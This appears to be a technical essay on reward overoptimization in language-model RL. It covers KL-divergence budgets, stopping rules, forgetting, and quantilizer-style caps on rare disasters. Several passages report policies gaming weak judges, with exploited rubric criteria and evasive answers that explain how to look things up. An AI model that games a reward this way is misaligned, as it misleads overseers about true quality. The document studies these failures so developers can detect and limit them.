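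They also compared RL with best-of-n at an equal divergence of 4 nats (5.8 bits), which looks like the comparison that Gao and colleagues advised against. They did this to test whether a policy exploits a proxy from its own model family more easily than one from another family. They calculated that difference within each method before comparing the methods, which makes the result less vulnerable to KL divergence growing at different rates in the two methods. They found that same-family proxies were no easier to exploit under either method.

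### Rubrics, judges and verifiers

Much RL in 2026 uses language models as judges. In rubric-based RL, a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. True quality also rises and then falls under this kind of reward as optimization continues.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, about 20 times as expensive, gave the models a "gold" score. On hard medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The two smaller models' gold scores also fell after peaking. Randomly leaving out some grading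 criteria at each step left the peaks about the same but usually made the later falls smaller.

Whether true quality falls at all can depend on the quality of the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weak judge and, separately, with a strong one. On an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

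*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also reports early gains and late reversals in quality for policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge, with one run per setting. These studies show that quality can peak and then fall in newer kinds of RL. But they plot quality against training steps instead of divergence from the starting model, so they can't confirm the formula or give the peak in bits.

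When the reward comes from running code, the peak may disappear. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), the gold reward for best-of-n with a learned verifier peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 by n = 2,048. With a verifier that executed the code, the gold reward rose steadily to 0.83. By the best-of-n formula, the decline with the learned verifier happened between 7.6 and 9.6 bits. The 2022 curve would have kept 98% of its peak gain over that range, so real declines can be much steeper than it predicts.

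A verifier doesn't have to be perfect, though. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, randomly corrupted the rewards of an 8-billion-parameter model learning to program. With up to 20% of the rewards wrong, its scores late in training were on average within one percentage point of those from training without errors, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a threshold for this kind of noise. If the verifier accepts a larger share of correct answers than of incorrect ones, training drives out the incorrect answers, and if it accepts a smaller share, they come to dominate.

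Random errors, like regressional Goodhart, waste some of the optimization without reversing it, and a policy can't learn to trigger them. But the weak judge in the medical experiment made errors that the policy could learn to exploit. Among criteria that judge newly counted as met, the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The rise with the weak judge was about as large for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much optimization it can withstand.

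### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the quality of answers outside the dataset. At best it can pick the top answer from about 2pM candidates, whose gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Combining this with the square-root limit gives

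gold gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence in nats. Once K passes the logarithm of the useful data, more divergence can't raise this ceiling. They also construct policies that come within a constant factor of it. Taken together, their bounds suggest that each doubling of the data supports between half a bit and one bit more divergence.

The model leaves out much of what makes reward models useful, since real reward models generalize from the answers they have seen to similar new ones. It represents this generalization only through p, which nobody can observe. The formula is therefore better for predicting how a budget should grow than for setting its level.

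To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples (11.6 bits). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. For the larger proxies, √(log M) did significantly better than log M. Results were similar when noise flipped a third of the preference labels and when exponential tilting replaced best-of-n. They did not train any policies, so the law is untested for RL.

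### Setting a stopping point

Nothing in these experiments gives a universal limit in bits. The peak depends on the optimization method, the reward model and its data, so a developer has to calibrate for each combination:

1. Run a pilot, save checkpoints, and estimate KL(policy‖reference) in nats for each one.
2. Have people, or a strong judge that plays no part in training, score each checkpoint's answers.
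3. Subtract the starting model's score to get the gain R, and divide by d.
4. Plot R/d against ln d for RL, or against d for best-of-n. If the curve fits, the points lie on a straight line with intercept α and slope −β.
5. Calculate the peak and choose a stopping point below it.
6. Score the model again near that point and refit.

In an invented example, an RL run's gain R is 0.92 at 4 nats (5.8 bits) and 1.39 at 25 nats (36 bits). Between these points, R/d falls from 0.46 to 0.28 while ln d rises by 0.92, so β is about 0.2 and α about 0.6. The predicted peak is at about 79 bits. A real calibration needs more than two points, because a line fits any two points exactly, even if the formula is wrong.

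The prediction will be rough. If the estimate of β is 10% too high or too low, the predicted peak moves to 46 or 153 bits, respectively. But both curves are flat near the top, so even a large error in the stopping point reduces true quality only slightly.

| KL at the stopping point | Best-of-n: share of peak gain kept | RL: share of peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 75% | 85% |
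| Half the peak's | 91% | 95% |
| Twice the peak's | 83% | 92% |
| Four times the peak's | 0% | 61% |

A sensible default is to stop at half the number of bits at which true quality is predicted to peak. This gives up at most 9% of the gain if the prediction is right, and it protects against the sharper declines seen in some later experiments. A developer can end the run at that point or tune a KL penalty until the run settles there.

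HedgeTune, the tuning method by Khalaf and colleagues, can find where true quality peaks under best-of-n without fitting a curve. Its stopping condition gives positive weight only to answers above the proxy percentile e^(−1/n), which is roughly the top 1/n. Going beyond n = 1,000 therefore helps only if answers in about the top 0.1% have higher true quality than those ranked just below them. The sample of scored answers must contain enough of these top answers to measure that difference.

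If the developer later trains the reward model on more comparisons, they can use the data law to adjust the limit provisionally. Going from 20,000 to 160,000 comparisons is three doublings, so a best-of-n limit of 9 bits could rise to between 10.5 and 12 bits. The developer would need to recalibrate for a different kind of reward model.

Some methods stop optimizing the model on their own before true quality falls. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a variant of direct preference optimization that avoided the decline in quality because it settled at a d of about 5.5, or 44 bits, when the penalty was weak. This figure comes from one summarization task and can't be generalized to other runs.

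Other stopping rules don't use the distance from the starting model. *EvalStop* (2026) ends a run after a set number of consecutive falls in an outside evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. This needs no formula, but it requires gold scores throughout the run. It can also stop too soon, since Khalaf and colleagues show that gold reward can fall first and rise later.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for rubric-based RL that takes less compute and uses a different KL divergence. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely the same policy would be to write them without seeing the rubric. The average difference per token estimates the KL divergence between the policy's answers with and without the rubric. This divergence shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the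 point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to detect that peak.

Any of these rules is only as reliable as the gold score it uses, and an average gold score can miss drastic changes in behavior. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Llama policies trained against a Llama proxy learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. On a separate set of factual questions, they left 98% unanswered, and their share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. Their average gold reward on ordinary prompts had only leveled off, so a developer should also test specific behaviors at the chosen stopping point.

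## Comparing training methods and training stages

Most language models go through several optimization methods in turn, and a developer has to calibrate a stopping point separately for each. KL divergence gives a figure in bits for each stage, whether pretraining, SFT or RL. But these figures don't add up to a total, and a stage with more bits isn't necessarily more important.

### Stage divergences do not add

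Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.01 after pretraining, 0.1 after SFT and 0.5 after RL. We group all other answers together.

| Comparison (illustration) | Calculation | KL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model against pretrained model | 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.99) | 0.21 bits |
| RL model against SFT model | 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) | 0.74 bits |
| RL model against pretrained model | 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99) | 2.33 bits |

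The divergences for the two stages sum to 0.95 bits, less than half of the overall divergence. SFT made the answer ten times more likely, but the answer was still rare afterwards, so that tenfold rise got a weight of only 0.1 in the average for that stage. The answer is common in the final model, so the same rise gets a weight of 0.5 in the overall divergence.

The sum can also be too high. In the earlier example, moving a model from 25% good answers to 90% took 1.37 bits. Training it back to 25% would take another 1.72 bits, but the model would end up where it started, with a divergence of zero.

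For three successive models P₀, P₁ and P₂, the exact relationship is

KL(P₂‖P₀) = KL(P₂‖P₁) + Σ P₂(y) · log₂ [ P₁(y) / P₀(y) ].

The last term is the log-ratio for the step from P₀ to P₁, averaged over the final model's answers. In the table's example it is 1.59 bits, and adding 0.74 bits gives the correct total of 2.33 bits.

Developers can therefore get entries that do add up by sampling answers from the final model, scoring those answers with every saved checkpoint, and crediting each stage with the average log-ratio between the checkpoints after and before it. Each entry measures how much the stage contributed to what the final model writes, and it can be negative. In the there-and-back example, the first stage gets −1.72 bits and the second gets +1.72.

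Ordinary stage divergences add exactly if every stage only discards answers and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged, though real training rarely meets this condition. For example, keeping the best quarter of all answers takes 2 bits and keeping the best half of those takes 1 more, which leaves the best eighth, at 3 bits.

Many small updates in the same direction can produce a total divergence much larger than the sum of their individual divergences. If a quantity is normally distributed and training shifts its average without changing its spread, the divergence grows with the square of the shift. Ten updates of 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) each then take the model 10 nats (14.4 bits) from its starting point if they all push in the same direction, but only 1 nat (1.4 bits) if they push in unrelated directions. A developer who compares each updated model only with the previous one can't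 distinguish these cases.

### A ledger for one answer

The illustrative figures below show what the stages might look like for a 500-token answer. They assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a pretrained model whose own text has an entropy of 3 bits per token.

| Stage (illustration) | Reference | Bits per token | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All tokens equally likely | 13.6 | 6,800 |
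| SFT | Pretrained model | 0.43 (0.3 nats) | 216 |
| RL | SFT checkpoint | 0.07 (0.05 nats) | 36 |
| Best-of-16 | RL model | Not applicable | 2.6 at most |

The rate in the SFT row comes from *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), where most fine-tuning runs stayed within a KL of 0.3 per token, presumably in nats. Those runs adapted finished models to new tasks, and turning a pretrained model into an assistant could well require a higher KL per token.

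In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on three tasks. If their figures are in nats per answer, the divergence ranged from 0.4 to 71 nats (0.6 to 102 bits) after RL and from 3 to 1,255 nats (4 to 1,810 bits) after SFT. RL had the smallest divergence for each model on each task. They measured KL(base‖tuned), the opposite direction from the ledger, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

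In the ledger, pretraining has about 190 times as many bits as RL, but that ratio doesn't measure how risky each stage is or how much it changes the model. Nearly all of the pretraining bits go to producing language at all, and a harmless recipe scores as many bits as instructions for making a poison if the two texts are equally long and equally predictable.

All of RL's bits can come from changing one consequential habit. Suppose an SFT model that manages files deletes without asking only once in 1,000 times. If RL makes it always delete without asking and changes nothing else, the divergence is about 10 bits, or 0.15% of the figure in the pretraining row. Training the model to always use one greeting, when it previously chose among 1,000 with equal probability, also takes about 10 bits.

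The risk from RL also depends on the capabilities the model gained in pretraining. Ten bits of optimization toward breaking into computers adds a lot of risk if the model has the skills to do it, and very little otherwise.

### Does the same KL have the same effect?

KL would be more useful for comparing training methods if a given number of bits had similar consequences whichever method produced them. The best evidence that this sometimes happens is about forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task.

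In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO on the same prompts. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there was no KL penalty. They varied the settings over dozens of runs, which let them compare SFT and RL models that had reached the same score on the new task.

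Then they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense and coding. When RL and SFT models scored equally on the new task, the RL models had kept much more of their old ability. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss on the unrelated benchmarks.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict the loss of performance on old tasks regardless of the training method. The best predictor was KL(base‖tuned), averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can calculate it without data from old tasks, which is convenient because a general-purpose model has too many old tasks to list.

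KL(base‖tuned), the reverse of the direction we have used to measure optimization, is large when the tuned model has nearly stopped writing something the base model often wrote. That makes it a natural candidate for predicting forgetting. As an invented example, suppose a base model uses two styles equally often and training leaves it using one of them 99.9% of the time. KL(tuned‖base) is then 0.99 bits and can never exceed 1 bit, however rare the other style becomes. KL(base‖tuned) is already 3.98 bits and grows without limit as the other style becomes rarer.

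In the cleanest test, which used a toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. During fine-tuning, any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd digit, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

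SFT and RL runs fell on a single curve when plotted against KL(base‖tuned). A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, meaning that it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. When they repeated SFT with two different arbitrary sets of labels, the tradeoff between learning and forgetting changed, but the curve against KL stayed the same. Other candidates did worse:

| Predictor of forgetting in the toy problem | R² of a quadratic fit |
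|---|---|
| KL(base‖tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned‖base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, by two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. That is plausible, but real exceptions to the rule would also loosen the fit.

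### The oracle test

A third factor could drive both KL and forgetting. To check, Shenfeld and colleagues varied the KL directly by choosing the SFT labels. Their toy problem is simple enough that they could calculate the "oracle" labeling, which is the 100% accurate labeling closest to the base network.

Equally accurate policies can diverge from the base network by very different amounts. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the base network gives 40% to the label 4, 5% to each of the other four even labels, and 40% to the odd labels together. The closest accurate policy drops the odd labels and scales up the even ones, so the label 4 rises to 67%. Its KL(tuned‖base) is log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits. A policy that labels every even digit 0 is just as accurate, but its divergence is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.32 bits.

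SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's tradeoff between learning and forgetting. These results are good evidence that forgetting depends on the distribution the model learns, and that RL reduces forgetting only through its tendency to find a distribution close to the starting model's.

RL seems to find a solution close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own outputs. On the chemistry task, an RL variant that learned only from correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that learned from other models' answers, including wrong ones, behaved like SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether training also made wrong answers less likely.

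There is also a theoretical argument. As we saw, keeping only the base model's correct answers gives the lowest KL(tuned‖base) of any perfectly accurate policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the accurate policy closest to the base model, among those the model can represent.

However, the proof and the experiments use different directions of KL. If the base model ever gives wrong answers, KL(base‖tuned) is infinite for every policy that never does, so it can't identify which of those policies is closest to the base model. The theorem therefore supports the experimental finding only loosely.

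### Where the relationship weakens

Chen and colleagues also found that models forget less when trained with RL than with SFT. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on Countdown, SFT gained 25.5 points but lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks, while GRPO gained 60.4 points and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

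But the correlation between KL(base‖tuned) and forgetting was only 0.52 across 18 runs. These runs trained the two smallest models on each task with three methods: GRPO, SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and "self-SFT" on the starting model's own correct answers.

The correlation is weak partly because it pools the tasks. The SFT and self-SFT runs on Countdown had divergences of about 800 to 1,250 nats, compared with 3 to 61 on the other tasks, but did not show correspondingly more forgetting. If we calculate the correlation separately for each task from the published figures, it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the others.

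Those correlations are higher mostly because GRPO scored low on both quantities. In comparisons between SFT and self-SFT, the model with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of six cases. In this experiment, KL separated RL from SFT very well but did not help in choosing between the two kinds of SFT.

Self-SFT also fits poorly with the theory in *RL's Razor*. It trains on the starting model's own correct answers, which follow the distribution closest to that model, yet it produced large divergences and a lot of forgetting. This is probably because Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per prompt and trained on them for two epochs, so the models could learn the wording of those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. When they drew new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch, forgetting was mild or absent.

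Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *GFT* (2026), SFT again diverged most from the base model and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO stayed close. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, the RL model diverged more but kept more of its old ability.

They suggest looking inside the network instead. The RL model kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that mattered for the task in the base model, while the SFT model kept 52%. But this isn't a clean counterexample to *RL's Razor*, because their RL run started from the SFT model and they measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one.

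In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, safety and helpfulness both fell as the divergence grew, but larger models lost less at the same divergence.

For one model and one new task, KL is a reasonable guide to whether RL or SFT will do more damage to old abilities, but it doesn't carry over well to other tasks or model sizes. Forgetting is only one side effect, and these experiments don't test whether SFT and RL exploit a flawed reward equally at the same KL. The older comparison of RL with best-of-n, in which RL used far more KL, suggests that they may not.

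### Bits supplied by training

People also use "bits" for the information that training gives a model. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares this quantity for pretraining and RL.

In pretraining, the model learns from every token. An untrained model can learn at most about 16 bits from each one, the information needed to pick one token out of roughly 100,000. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the next token provides about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord puts the remaining information at about 3 bits.

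As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity by the number of tokens it trained on. Its parameters, about 10¹² of them, can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits per token. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because storage capacity doesn't measure how much the model has learned.

RL with a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. If the model succeeds with probability p, the reward carries

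−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

The result of a pass-or-fail attempt provides 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%, and 0.01 bits at one in 1,000. Reasoning models of 2025 often wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they received less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. By these figures, pretraining supplies at least 30,000 times as much information per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it succeeds or fails, the ratio is at least 3 million.

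Ord describes these figures as upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information it receives, a reward with partial credit can carry more than one bit, and a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment is worth less than a bit about whether a proof is correct. He guesses that RL makes up for its low information rate by being narrow, producing deep skill in the areas it covers but little breadth.

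RL still improves models surprisingly fast given these numbers. It often produces large gains in a few hundred steps, and occasionally in ten, which pretraining never does. SFT on successful answers gives the model something to learn from at every token, so it should easily beat RL if the number of bits per token determined how fast a model improved. It clearly didn't on Countdown, though Chen and colleagues found that on instruction following, SFT on a stronger model's answers produced larger gains than RL.

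The most convincing explanation is that pretraining and RL supply bits about different things. Pretraining bits are about which word comes next, and most words in a solution have little to do with whether it succeeds, while the RL reward measures success directly. The reward is noisy because a single reward applies to every token in an attempt, but over many attempts the noise averages out and the relevant signal accumulates.

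This explanation is compatible with Ord's arithmetic and leads to a similar view of RL's limits. RL can quickly improve something a model already does some of the time. It would be hopeless for learning a language from scratch, because that takes far more bits than the rewards could supply. The same reasoning suggests why developers train a model on examples of a skill before starting RL. The examples raise the success rate enough for rewards to carry useful information.

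### Bits stored in the update

A third quantity is the size of the update, or the storage needed for the changes that turn the old model into the new one. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small it could be. They froze the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a correction built from fixed random matrices. Training could adjust only the few numbers that controlled how those matrices combined. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, the whole update took 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

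They trained the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using either SFT or GRPO.

| Trained numbers | Size of update | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 1,920 bits (at 16 bits each) | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. Morris and colleagues explain the gap much as the argument above does. Example answers aren't labeled to show which of their features matter, so SFT has to store the irrelevant ones too. With RL, only features that correlate with reward build up over repeated attempts.

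Even RL supplied far more information than the update could hold. The run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the model received 90,000 rewards. These could carry up to 90,000 bits, but the update's 13 numbers could hold only 208 bits.

Those 208 bits work only in combination with the model's other 7.6 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already knew how to solve the problems and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. They also mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and all the tests were in mathematics. The result shows how small a useful update can be in a favorable case, but it doesn't establish that RL in general needs only a few bytes.

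The size of an update doesn't limit the KL divergence it can cause. A single stored bit could switch a model from answering in English to answering in French, with a divergence of hundreds of bits or more per answer. In the GSM8K result, going from 76% to 91% correct requires an average divergence of at least 0.11 bits per question. Over 2,000 separate questions, that adds up to at least 218 bits, which is more than the update contains. This is possible because the model uses the same 13 numbers for every question.

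Training methods also differ in how far they move the weights. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which make random changes to all the weights and favor those that raise the score. On Countdown, the two methods brought a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to similar accuracy, 56.4% for GRPO and 53.0% for evolution strategies. The weights moved about 1,000 times as far under evolution strategies, and the model's accuracy on an older commonsense test fell by about 10% from its best level, while it stayed stable under GRPO.

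In this case, a large movement of the weights accompanied forgetting, but in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy problem, the size of the movement predicted forgetting poorly. They also found that counting how many weights changed can be misleading. RL appeared to leave most weights unchanged only because the number format rounded small changes away. With a more precise format, the model performed identically and those weights no longer appeared unchanged.

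### Why a few bits can have a large effect

A few hundred bits going into a model can produce far more bits in its behavior, which may still seem suspicious. Theorists have studied this puzzle more generally, for any system that observes something and then acts. A natural conjecture is that each bit observed allows at most one extra bit of optimization.

A system is given a randomly chosen goal and then acts. Its bits of optimization are the amount of information about the goal that someone could recover from the outcome alone. If the outcome is the same whatever the goal, the system has no control and the count is zero.

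The conjecture looks right in simple cases. Suppose a light turns on exactly when a system's choice of heads or tails matches a hidden coin. A system that can't see the coin can't affect how often the light is on, so it achieves zero bits of optimization. If it sees the coin, it can choose whether the light is on, which is 1 bit of optimization for 1 bit of observation.

The conjecture is false. A counterexample is a machine that displays any million-bit message, but only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A guess at the password works about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so a sender who doesn't know it controls, on average, about a billionth of a bit of the display. Observing the password's 50 bits raises that to a million bits.

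Despite appearances, this is consistent with a theorem from control theory, which states that each bit of information about a system lets a controller remove at most one extra bit of the system's entropy. "Extra" means beyond the best that a blind controller could do from *any* starting situation. For the lock, that includes a situation in which the password happens to be the one the blind controller always enters. The baseline is then already about a million bits, so the entropy removed by using the 50-bit password to open the lock doesn't count as extra.

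A pretrained model can already produce a very wide range of behavior, and a short instruction or a small update can select which part of that range users see. Making that selection can take far fewer bits than describing the behavior itself.

The comparison is limited because RL has to find the password by trial and error. If the starting model succeeds once in 10¹⁵ attempts, it will practically never receive a reward during RL and will learn nothing. A modest number of reward bits is enough only when earlier training has made success reasonably common, so it makes little sense to credit the result to one stage alone. For the same reason, a short RL run or a tiny update is not evidence that a model's behavior has barely changed.

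Anyone who reports a number of bits therefore needs to name which of these quantities it is:

| Count | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | How improbable a result at least this good was under the reference | 3 bits for the best of eight equally likely outcomes |
| KL(policy‖reference) | How far the model's outputs have moved from the reference | 36 bits for RL in the ledger (illustration) |
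| Stage log-ratio, averaged over the final model's outputs | What one stage contributed to the overall divergence | 1.59 of 2.33 bits for SFT (illustration) |
| KL(base‖tuned) on the new task | How far the model has abandoned what it used to write | 3.98 bits for nearly dropping one of two styles (illustration) |
| Information supplied by training | The most that the training signal could teach | At most 1 bit per pass-or-fail attempt |
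| Size of the update | The storage needed to turn the old model into the new one | 208 bits for 13 trained numbers |

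## What a limit on divergence guarantees

A developer might promise that its new model will stay within 14.4 bits (10 nats) of an earlier, trusted model, as measured by KL(policy‖reference). This limits the average change in the model's outputs, but it does little to limit outputs that the trusted model almost never produced, which include most disasters. Some other divergences give much stronger guarantees for the same number of bits, but they are harder to check. None of these guarantees helps if the trusted model is unsafe.

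### Rare disasters under a KL limit

As an illustration, suppose the trusted model writes a usable recipe for a biological weapon once in a billion answers, and the new model does so once in a thousand. Nothing else about the answers changes. The divergence is then

0.001 · log₂(0.001/10⁻⁹) + 0.999 · log₂[0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁹)] = 0.01993 − 0.00144 ≈ 0.018 bits (0.013 nats).

A service that writes a million answers a day would go from producing one recipe about every three years to producing a thousand a day. The log-ratio for the recipe is almost 20 bits, but KL divergence weights it by only 0.001.

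We can also work out the worst case. Let p be the disaster's probability under the reference and q its probability under the new policy. Grouping all answers into "disaster" and "everything else" can't increase the divergence, so

KL ≥ q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The right side equals q·log(1/p) + (1 − q)·log[1/(1 − p)] minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. The middle term is never negative, and the entropy is at most log 2, or one bit. That leaves KL ≥ q·log(1/p) − log 2, which rearranges to

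q ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/p).

For p = 10⁻⁹ and a KL of 10 nats, this gives (10 + 0.69)/20.7 = 0.52. The developer could keep its promise even if the new model wrote the recipe in about half of its answers.

| Limit | Highest chance under a KL limit | Highest chance under a max-divergence limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 bits (0.1 nats) | 0.7% | 1.1 in a billion |
| 1.4 bits (1 nat) | 5.9% | 2.7 in a billion |
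| 7.2 bits (5 nats) | 27% | 148 in a billion |
| 14.4 bits (10 nats) | 52% | 22,000 in a billion |

The KL column comes from the first inequality, which is tighter than the simple formula when the limit is small. Real training runs are well within this range. The film-review model that Amini and colleagues measured was 9.75 bits from its starting point, and at that distance a one-in-a-billion output could appear in up to 36% of answers.

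The bound describes the worst outcome a limit allows, and training usually leads to something much less bad. Training does not push a policy toward a disaster unless the reward favors it. But a flawed reward may favor one, and a KL penalty is then a weak defense. Suppose the penalty coefficient is 0.05, which corresponds to a tilt of β = 20. If one output has a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0, the optimal policy produces that output 33% of the time.

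### Capping the largest ratio

Max-divergence uses the largest log-ratio instead of the average, so a rare output can't hide behind a small weight. If the max-divergence is at most b bits, no output's probability rises by more than a factor of 2^b. Adding up the outputs in any group A gives

P(A) ≤ 2^b · Q(A).

A cap of 10 nats lets a probability rise by a factor of about 22,000, so the one-in-a-billion recipe has a probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The same cap on KL would allow a probability of up to 0.52.

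If every output has a harm score of zero or more, the new policy's average harm is also at most 2^b times the reference's. The developer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful.

KL divergence and max-divergence are both Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a number called the order, which Zhang and colleagues use to study rewards with extreme values. KL is the divergence at order 1, max-divergence is the limit as the order goes to infinity, and the value never falls as the order rises. The order-2 divergence is log(1 + χ²), where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is one less than the average of P(y)/Q(y) over the policy's outputs. An order-2 limit of 10 nats would allow the recipe in at most 0.47% of answers.

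Max-divergence is also easier to track through several training stages. If one stage is capped at 3 bits and the next at 4 bits, the final model is at most 7 bits from the starting point.

Showing that a model stays within the cap is difficult, because the answer with the largest ratio may not appear in any sample. Ordinary RL doesn't impose such a cap, so a developer who wants one has to build it into the process that produces the answers.

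One simple way to enforce a limit uses the probabilities P(y) and Q(y) of a finished answer y under the trained and reference models. The developer draws y from the trained model and keeps it with probability 2^b·Q(y)/P(y), or always if that number exceeds 1. If the developer rejects the answer, the user gets a new one drawn from the reference model. Every answer is then at most 2^b + 1 times as likely as it is under the reference model.

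### Quantilizers and best-of-n

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more selective design with the same kind of guarantee. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes a "quantilizer" as an agent that ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent. The base distribution might, for example, weight each action by how likely a human is to take it.

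A quantilizer samples from the top share w of the base distribution and leaves the relative probabilities of those actions unchanged. Each of them becomes 1/w times as likely, so the quantilizer's KL divergence and max-divergence are both exactly log₂(1/w) bits. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of 3.3 bits and at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost. A 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of 6.6 bits and at most 100 times the expected cost. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected utility.

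The rewind-and-repeat method described earlier draws answers until one clears a threshold. If the threshold admits the top share w, the method turns a language model into a quantilizer. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with a factor of n, because an answer must appear among the n draws to win, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability. Best-of-1,000 can therefore raise a one-in-a-billion answer to at most one in a million. Its KL divergence is 8.5 bits, but an arbitrary policy with the same divergence could produce that answer 32% of the time.

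The factor grows quickly if the developer selects piece by piece. Keeping the best of four candidates at each of ten paragraphs can make a complete answer up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely. This is a serious weakness of quantilizing each of an agent's actions separately. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps, each with a 10% chance under the base distribution. The whole plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance, but a 0.1-quantilizer applied at every step could carry it out every time. To rule this out, the cap has to apply to the whole sequence of actions.

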